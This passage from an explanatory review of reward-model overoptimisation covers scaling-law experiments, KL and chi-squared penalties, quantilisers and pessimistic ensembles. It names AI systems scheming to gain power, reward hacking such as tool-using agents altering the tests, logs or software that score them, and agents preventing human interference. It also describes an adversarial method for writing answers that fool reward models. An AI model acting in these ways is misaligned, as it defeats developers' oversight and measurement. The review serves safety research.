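about that group. Information about one group says nothing about the others, because their rewards are independent. The model therefore needs 1,000 × 8.5 = 8,500 bits in total. Developers can't save anything by concentrating on some of the groups. Identifying a safe outcome with certainty takes about 10 bits, so doing this for 900 groups and ignoring the other 100 would take about 9,000 bits.

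The term σ̄/2 comes from the general case, where rewards can be negative. The proof replaces negative rewards with zero, which raises the average under an arbitrary goal by at most σ̄/2.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that maximising an arbitrary reward leads to poor outcomes, and shows how much information a reward model needs to do better. It doesn't prove that most reachable states are catastrophic. In the simplified case, the shares of safe outcomes and safe policies are both assumed.

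The theorem covers only reward functions that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a system that learns to imitate people's actions. It also assumes that developers finalize the reward model before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the reward model as the agent works could reduce how much developers have to specify in advance, but they leave it to future research to determine when this would prevent catastrophe.

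Another assumption is that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A kitchen contains far more food than poison, so the outcomes a household robot can easily reach are better than average. But these might be only a tiny share of the outcomes available to an agent that could rearrange the whole planet.

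The strongest assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes, or groups of similar outcomes, are independent and come from the same distribution. Every uninformed reward function is then as good as any other. But an uninformed reward function only has to be independent of what a particular designer wants, so it can still reflect preferences that all designers share. If everyone wants humanity to survive, a fixed reward for outcomes in which it survives contains no information about any one designer. Maximising it could still go badly, but probably not as badly as maximising random scores. With realistic preferences, V̄ might therefore be much closer to V₀, or even above it, in which case no threshold could fit between them. The theorem rules this out by assuming that developers have to specify even survival separately for each group of outcomes.

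### Does training choose at random?

A counting argument is an inference that an outcome is likely because it can happen in more ways than the alternatives. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise the counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer because so many different goals would lead to scheming. A schemer is an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later.

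Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail at ordinary tasks. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. With 19,999 possible answers to each remaining problem, there are 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit the training data. Nearly all of these functions get most of the other problems wrong, yet the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

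Networks can represent the bad functions. Researchers have deliberately trained image classifiers that are almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new images. Their parameters are usually close to those of ordinary classifiers. In one case, a network passed through a region full of bad solutions during training and still reached 98.5% accuracy on new images.

Most functions that agree with a set of human comparisons give almost arbitrary scores to unfamiliar states. But a trained reward model isn't chosen at random from those functions, so we can't infer how it scores unfamiliar states from what most of them do.

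In the discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a proper count does predict that networks generalise. A rule with a short description leaves more of the bits in a program's memory free to take any value, so more programs implement it. If a program has 1,000 bits, the rule for addition needs 200 and a table of memorised answers needs 900, then 2⁸⁰⁰ programs use the rule and only 2¹⁰⁰ use the table. But the simplest goal may be worthless to people, so this count doesn't necessarily favour the goals they want. Byrnes also argued that a schemer would give the right answers during training whatever its goal, so good performance wouldn't rule out any goal. That argument doesn't apply to a reward model that only outputs scores, because training penalises any scores that disagree with people's choices in the comparisons.

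Another commenter described an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this, even though many other rules would also have fitted the new episodes. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

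*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* treats counting as weak evidence rather than no evidence. One reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure that doesn't build in a lot of specific information about them. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, about measures. Only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, the author argues, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The author says nobody really knows how hard it is to build a selection process that favours AI systems that don't kill people.

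These objections don't refute the theorem, because it doesn't assume that training picks a reward model at random. The minimum number of bits applies however developers obtain the model. But the assumption that rewards are independent is also a choice of measure over what people might want, so the objection to arbitrary measures applies to it.

### What a trained reward model might lead to

A trained reward model has a lot of information about human preferences. A hundred thousand comparisons can provide up to 100,000 bits, which in the simplified case would cover almost 12,000 groups of outcomes, and a language model's knowledge of human writing could add much more. The outcome of maximising a random reward therefore shouldn't be used to predict the outcome of maximising a trained reward model. Whether the trained model has enough information still depends on how well that information generalises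 to outcomes that nobody has judged.

Belrose and Pope give an example of what a trained model's errors might lead to. A language model proposes surgical plans for a hospital, and the system chooses the plan that a classifier rates as least likely to result in a malpractice lawsuit. If the language model proposes an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect the chosen plan to be absurd, such as constantly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating on anyone. They don't expect it to be a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because blackmail isn't among the simple features that distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the training data. The chosen plan would be bad for patients but would not threaten humanity.

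This conclusion depends on what the system scores and how it searches. The classifier scores descriptions of plans, and the search covers only plans that the language model would write. By contrast, an agent that plans its own actions and is scored on what happens over many years might score higher by preventing people from interfering, even if its training data contained nothing like this.

Physical laws, limited resources and opposition from people also prevent an agent from reaching every state. Under the theorem, such restrictions reduce the information a reward model needs only if developers can predict them. In the simplified case, if the agent could always reach the same group of outcomes, developers would have to identify only one safe outcome, and 8.5 bits would be enough. If the reachable outcomes vary unpredictably, the model needs information about many alternatives. The best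 restriction leaves only harmless outcomes, like a thermostat that can't be set below 15 or above 25 degrees. Such a system is safe without a reward model, although more capable agents may get around restrictions that hold for weaker ones. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make even a reward based on little information useful.

A state can also be unlike the training data because it is better than anything people have experienced. Raters in 1700 couldn't have compared outcomes that involved vaccines or electric light, but most people today would prefer to have both. A world with a cure for cancer would also be unlike the training data. Marklund and colleagues note that superintelligence is promising because it could do things that people don't know how to do, such as finding that cure.

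This disproves the claim that all unfamiliar states are bad, but it is compatible with the claim that most of them are. Trillions of possible futures could be wonderful and still be a tiny share of the total. The world also changed gradually between 1700 and the present. People usually tried new things on a small scale and could often abandon the ones they disliked. A reward model fitted to judgements from 1700 might have correctly given a high score to warm, well-lit homes, but its training data would have included nothing about how two centuries of burning coal affect the climate.

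## What has happened when learned reward models were optimised hard?

We can't work out from theory how a trained reward model will score outcomes that nobody has judged, but we can find out by experiment, at least when the outcomes are a language model's answers. Researchers push the reward model's score as high as they can and have a better judge rate the resulting answers. The judge's ratings have often first risen and then fallen, and many of the answers that the reward model overrated were garbled or beside the point. A bad answer to a test prompt can't do much damage, though, so these results are easier to interpret as a measure of the reward model's error than of the danger of maximising it.

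### A stand-in for human judgement

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model to judge answers, because following a whole training run would take far too many human ratings. They called InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices. Then they maximised a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed. Human error does not affect this set-up, so any loss comes from the smaller model's failure to match the gold one.

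They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and the reward model's favourite wins. Best-of-n moves the policy away from its starting point by a KL divergence of

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.8 for n = 16. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score closely followed

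best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The number α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. With 16 answers, d is 1.355 and the gain is 1.355 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.355) = 0.90 standard deviations of the gold score.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
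|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

On this curve, a short search gets most of the benefit, and a very long one loses it all. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Nobody has tested the range in the last row.

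If the small reward model's errors had been normally distributed and independent of the gold score, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the gold score's fall to answers unlike the reward model's training data.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise. When the researchers plotted gold score against the small model's score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

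### The winning answers to a riddle

One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter reward model scored highest as the number of candidates grew.

| Answers to choose from | Winning answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
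| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled to explore a rock deposit | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model scored the right answer highest among ten candidates, but later gave a higher score to an answer involving a tornado. The later top-scoring answers are still fluent sentences, and most relate to holes or liquid. They resemble a good answer in form but don't solve the problem.

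The gold model was wrong too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. A gold score is therefore only a better estimate of the true reward, and a search that exploits errors shared by both models can raise it without improving the true reward. Scores for a single prompt also fluctuate, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models did better. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started from better answers, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

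More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also calculated what might happen if developers collected new comparisons and refitted the reward model during training. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model and the same α and β. The total gain is then

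k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refitting over k rounds adds βd log k to the gain, so four rounds add 1.39βd. The calculation assumes the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k, because otherwise the gain would grow without limit.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they fitted to its choices have 0.6 to 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

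That peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M. The diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow rise with a simple model. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. If the rewards of different answers are independent, the data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. Suppose a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. An optimiser can then do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and K is the permitted KL divergence, the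 gain over the average is limited to

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, so the gain can't exceed 3.6σ, and raising K above 6.4 doesn't raise this limit. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, would raise the peak by only 40%.

The bound describes when further optimisation stops raising the gold score, but not how far the score falls afterwards. It also leaves out generalisation from one answer to another, which a neural reward model depends on. Aouad and colleagues used neither human judges nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

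### Does the gold score always fall?

Scores can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which formula is better.

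*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, lists of criteria for marking answers. In one medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training. The training score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points, so the gold score ended at about 28%, slightly below its peak. In a science experiment, the gold score fell by 22 points within 600 steps.

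But an imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce such a curve. One that gives every answer a point too many, for example, still ranks them correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select answers without further training. With these methods, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and later recover, depending on the conditions.

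In *APLOT* (2025), the gold score kept rising over the whole range of optimisation tested when a reward model chose among answers to 300 unfamiliar prompts. The reward model had been fitted to 40,000 comparisons using the paper's proposed method, which adapts the required gap between the scores of better and worse answers. This is good evidence that a better reward model can be optimised harder before the gold score peaks. It can't rule out a peak beyond that range, and the gold score came from another learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which other researchers have managed to fool.

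### Searching for overrated answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model specifically to write bad answers that a reward model would score highly. They used a second reward model to recognise the bad ones. As long as the target model's score for an answer was above its average for ordinary answers, the attacker's reward was

(target's score) − λ × (second model's score),

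usually with λ above 1. Suppose λ is 1.5. An answer that gets 1.2 from the target and −2.0 from the second model earns the attacker 4.2, while a good answer that gets 1.2 from both earns −0.6. The attacker therefore learns to write answers on which the two models disagree as much as possible.

The targets included Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and two Nvidia models with 70 and 340 billion parameters, all among the top performers on RewardBench. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against each. Success meant that the target scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one and a separate judge disagreed. The judges were people and two large language models. Some of the overrated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. These answers are further from good ones than the pothole was, since any reader would notice the fault at once.

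How often optimisation finds a reward model's serious failures depends heavily on the search method. Bukharin and colleagues counted an answer as a serious failure if the reward model scored it above average but a gold model placed it in roughly the bottom 5%. Their attack found such an answer for every test prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning, run for three times as many steps as gave the best results, produced one for only 1.3% of the prompts.

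The experiment shows that someone looking for a badly overrated answer can easily find one. It doesn't show that these answers top the reward model's ranking, because the attacker only had to keep the score above average, and some good answers may score even higher.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than one the reward model had overrated, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models could train on the new reward models for three times as many steps before quality fell. A different attack might still succeed, because the added pairs targeted the errors this one had found.

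### Rewording the same answer

Reward models also make mistakes when nobody has optimised against them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of answers from RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. They paraphrased sentences, added typing errors, put ten quotation marks on each side of a text, and appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" five times. Ten leading reward models all became less accurate, and some alterations pushed accuracy below chance.

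In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had evidently relied partly on the box, which the original benchmark could not have shown.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The table compares it with a standard reward model.

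| Type of prompt | Standard model, original | Standard model, altered | Penalised model, original | Penalised model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy in every category, even though most of the alterations weren't paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original answers. On safety prompts, the penalised model was less accurate than the unpenalised one even after the alterations. Still, when Wu and colleagues used the two models to improve a language model's answers, the penalised one led to the better answer in up to 59% of comparisons.

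These alterations were the same for every reward model and were not tailored to exploit any particular one. Wu and colleagues expect targeted changes to do more damage, which is consistent with the high success rate of the attack by Bukharin and colleagues.

### Errors that help training

An error in the reward model can also help, depending on the path training takes. In the analysis by Shang and colleagues, errors on very rare or low-scoring answers usually do no harm in policy gradient training. The exception is when an excellent answer scores below the policy's average, because training then discourages the answer it should find.

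The same analysis explains how too low a score for a common but mediocre answer can speed up learning. In its simplest version, each answer y has a number that determines its probability, called a logit, and the logit changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V).

Here π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain probability much faster than a rare excellent one.

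Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and 699 bad answers each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.1%. The average reward is −0.458. The logit of the mediocre answer rises at a rate of 0.3 × 1.258 = 0.377, and that of the best answer at 0.001 × 1.458 = 0.0015, about 260 times more slowly. The mediocre answer therefore becomes more likely, and the best one becomes rarer. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the policy changes little after that.

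If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average drops to −0.998 and only the best answer scores above it, so training moves straight towards that answer. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The effect depends on how the policy represents the answers. If the best and mediocre answers have similar features, learning one may help with the other.

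Both versions of the reward have the same optimum, so comparing their highest-scoring answers would not reveal that one of them may leave the policy stuck at 0.8 for a very long time. A moderate error can be harmful in the same way. If a common bad answer gets a middling score, training may stall there even though the reward model ranks the best answer first.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two instructions at once. When the model got half a point for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one. When it got a point only for satisfying both, it could learn both. The opposite happened with some pairs of instructions, so withholding partial credit isn't a general remedy.

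A planner that compares every option directly wouldn't get stuck in this way, and it would find a badly overrated answer even if such answers were rare. A reward model may therefore look safer in policy gradient training than it would be under a more thorough search.

### What mild failures say about catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues observe that most recorded cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its reward, are benign, and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also notes that language models tend to fail by learning to look good under evaluation without doing what people wanted, and that they rarely collapse completely.

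This record is some evidence that learned reward models don't fail completely outside their training data. Even the pothole answer is recognisably an attempt at the riddle. But systems that can only write text would produce mild failures whether or not their reward models had catastrophic optima. Marklund and colleagues would also expect errors to do little harm while systems are weak. So the mild failures so far hardly help us decide between the optimistic and pessimistic views.

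The measurements would also miss a rare disaster, because a gold score averaged over 128 prompts barely changes if one answer is terrible. The scale compares answers with other answers, so a drop of one standard deviation doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm to people.

The possible harm grows when systems can act. Wang and colleagues classify reward exploits by what the system manipulates. A chatbot may add length or flattery, invent reasoning to support an answer it guessed, or exploit the blind spots of the model that judges it. An agent with access to tools can also alter the tests, logs or software that determine its score. The systems in the experiments on written answers had no such access, so those experiments couldn't have revealed this behaviour. Wang and colleagues expect more capable systems to move from adding length or flattery towards altering what determines their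 score, but a classification of known cases can't show how often this will happen.

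## Can the search be kept near familiar states, and at what cost?

If a reward model is reliable only near its training data, developers can try to keep the agent there. They choose a base policy whose behaviour they know, such as a language model before reinforcement learning, decide how to measure the agent's distance from it, and limit that distance. The limit's guarantees depend on the measure, because a policy can be close to the base policy by one measure and far from it by another. Any such limit helps the agent avoid unfamiliar disasters, but it also keeps the agent away from unfamiliar behaviour that would succeed.

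### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence from the score. The agent then maximises

E_π[V] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where V is the reward model's score, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the agent's own answers. Lambert notes that people in the field often call it a distance, although it lacks the formal properties of one. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues describe.

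At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so V − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(x) = π₀(x) × e^(V(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting, and it is what a Boltzmann optimiser with power 1/β does.

Suppose the base policy writes an ordinary answer with a score of 0 99.9% of the time and an overrated answer with a score of 10 the other 0.1%. With β = 5, the tilted policy writes the overrated answer 0.7% of the time. This rises to 13% with β = 2 and 96% with β = 1. Depending on β, the penalty can therefore keep the error negligible or let it appear in almost every answer.

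If the errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward, a weak penalty is safe. When true rewards have variance 1 and errors have variance s², tilting raises the average true reward by 1/β and the average error by s²/β. With s² = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the average true reward rises by 2 and the KL divergence is 2.02. Halving β doubles the gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit.

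### Why a rare, extreme answer is cheap

With heavy-tailed errors, the agent can earn an enormous score while hardly moving away from the base policy. Suppose the base policy writes an answer that scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise answers as before. Its average score goes up by about 15, whatever t is. If the base probability is q and the new one is α, the KL divergence is

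α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

The table compares this with the cost of the same change when scores follow a standard normal distribution. In that case, the average score rises by about 10.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |

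When the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by a given amount with a smaller KL penalty if it uses more extreme answers. It can write them less often, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their rarity under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score there are policies with an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies approaches its average under the base policy. They call this failure to improve on the base policy catastrophic Goodhart.

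If the system can act, the result may be harmful. In the second row, the trained policy does something once in a hundred cases that the base policy would do once in a billion, yet the KL divergence is only 0.15. If the action is irreversible, that small divergence doesn't make the policy safe.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward could still rise. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. Suppose an AI system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it writes a wildly overrated one, and how overrated that one is. Making the overrated answers more extreme uses up more of the cap, so the system has to reduce its divergence elsewhere. Once most of its score comes from those answers, it loses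 less score by lowering quality than by writing them less often.

Capping scores prevents this but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent. If its reward stops rising or falling beyond certain limits, the agent has no incentive to make gains or avoid losses beyond those limits.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

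Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model. The chat model would produce that sequence with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the average score by only 0.026. Restricting a policy to the top one in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary answers would result in the same divergence and raise the score far more.

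This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, though light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a stronger search might have found higher scores. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward should keep rising, yet in OpenAI's experiments it often falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. For example, if a model's scores are wrong only for mediocre answers, nearly all the highest scores may go to mediocre answers, even though the errors are normally distributed. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

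### Penalties that weigh rare actions more heavily

The chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm with the ratio itself:

χ² = E_π[π/π₀ − 1].

The χ² divergence is closely related to the coverage ratio, but it uses the average factor by which the policy makes its own actions more likely, instead of the largest. In the three heavy-tailed rows above, χ² is about 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. It rises as the overrated answers become more extreme, while the KL divergence falls.

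Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that this divergence limits how far the true reward can fall. Let r be the correlation between score and true reward under the base policy, and let ΔV and ΔU be the policy's gains in average score and average true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. We can split the score into r times the true reward and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can change the average of any quantity with variance 1 by at most √χ², so the remainder contributes at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the score. The rest of the gain must come from true reward:

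ΔU ≥ (ΔV − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8, a policy that raises the score by 1 at a χ² of 1.44 must raise the true reward by at least 0.35. If the same gain in score requires a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

Unlike the theorem about light tails, this bound doesn't require errors to be independent of the true reward. But r is the correlation over everything the base policy might do, and developers have to estimate it from a sample. A sample that misses a rare, very large error will make r look too high.

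Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing policies by how often they visit each state, instead of by how they act in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step is close to it in its actions, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

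The table gives the median true reward across five runs in their experiments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
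| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, maximising any of the proxies gave a worse result than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, for instance, self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that vehicles already on the motorway could go faster. The χ² penalty on visits improved on the base policy in all five tests. Much of the improvement came from comparing visits, since a KL penalty on visits did almost as well in the glucose test, at −48.9. In the pandemic simulation, even the best method achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

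These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. Developers without access to the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. Penalising the difference in visits also requires a second network to estimate that difference, and the estimate can be wrong.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about language models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) combines the KL and χ² penalties and uses χ² to bound how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from its training data to another policy's answers. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites evidence that this combination reduces overoptimisation more than KL alone, but notes that these penalties still lack a unified theory.

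### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which limits the largest ratio directly. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the most profitable plan even if it crashed the market. A quantiliser ranks the plans that a base policy might produce and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

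If D(a) is the base probability of plan a, the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the plan's hidden harm, which is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (expected harm under the base policy)/q.

The proof holds regardless of which plans are harmful or how large the errors are. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution and are exact, except that one plan in a million causes a disaster with a loss of 1,000 points. The expected harm under the base policy is 0.001 points.

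| Fraction q | Average score | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The score rises slowly as q shrinks, while the possible harm grows tenfold with each row. In this example the best guarantee is near the 1% row, but developers can find it only if they know how much harm the base policy does. If they believed disasters were a hundred times rarer than they are, they would choose too small a q.

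The guarantee also fails if the score can leave out benefits as well as harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that a quantiliser may then do worse than imitating the base policy. For example, if half of the plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the base policy breaks even on average. But if the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantiliser with q = 50% always picks a harmful plan.

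Carey tested quantilisers trained on human demonstrations of three games. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although its real task was to travel without falling over. Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three games, and the quantilisers did better than those agents. Only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping game, with q = 1%, clearly did better than imitation, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those, a pinball game, was the only test that met the theorem's conditions. Even there, the guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the quantilisers were networks that only approximated the chosen fraction of the demonstrations.

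The bound covers a single choice. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the quantiliser should choose whole plans rather than individual steps. The base policy also has to be safe. If 1% of its plans are harmful and they have the highest scores, a quantiliser with q = 1% always picks a harmful one.

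Cross and colleagues recommend designs like quantilisers over relying on training alone to get an agent's values right. The drawback is that the same factor of 1/q also limits how much more likely unusually good plans become. If the base policy would come up with a cure for some disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 1% does so at most once in ten billion. Quantilisers are therefore of little use to people who want a system to discover things they could hardly have thought of themselves.

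### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

Pessimistic methods let the agent go anywhere but lower the scores of states where the reward model may be wrong. A common way to find these states is to train several reward models (an ensemble) with different random starting points or training data, and see where they disagree. Suppose three models give a familiar plan scores of 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, and a strange plan 9, 4 and −1. The strange plan has the higher average, 4 against 3, but an agent that maximises the lowest score, or the average minus one standard deviation, chooses the familiar plan.

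Pessimism has a useful guarantee if the lowered score L never exceeds the true reward R. The agent picks the state ŝ with the highest L, so

R(ŝ) ≥ L(ŝ) ≥ L(s*),

where s* is the truly best state. The regret is therefore at most R(s*) − L(s*), which depends only on how pessimistic the method is about the best state. Errors elsewhere do no harm. If the best state has a true reward of 5 and a lowered score of 4.5, the agent loses at most 0.5.

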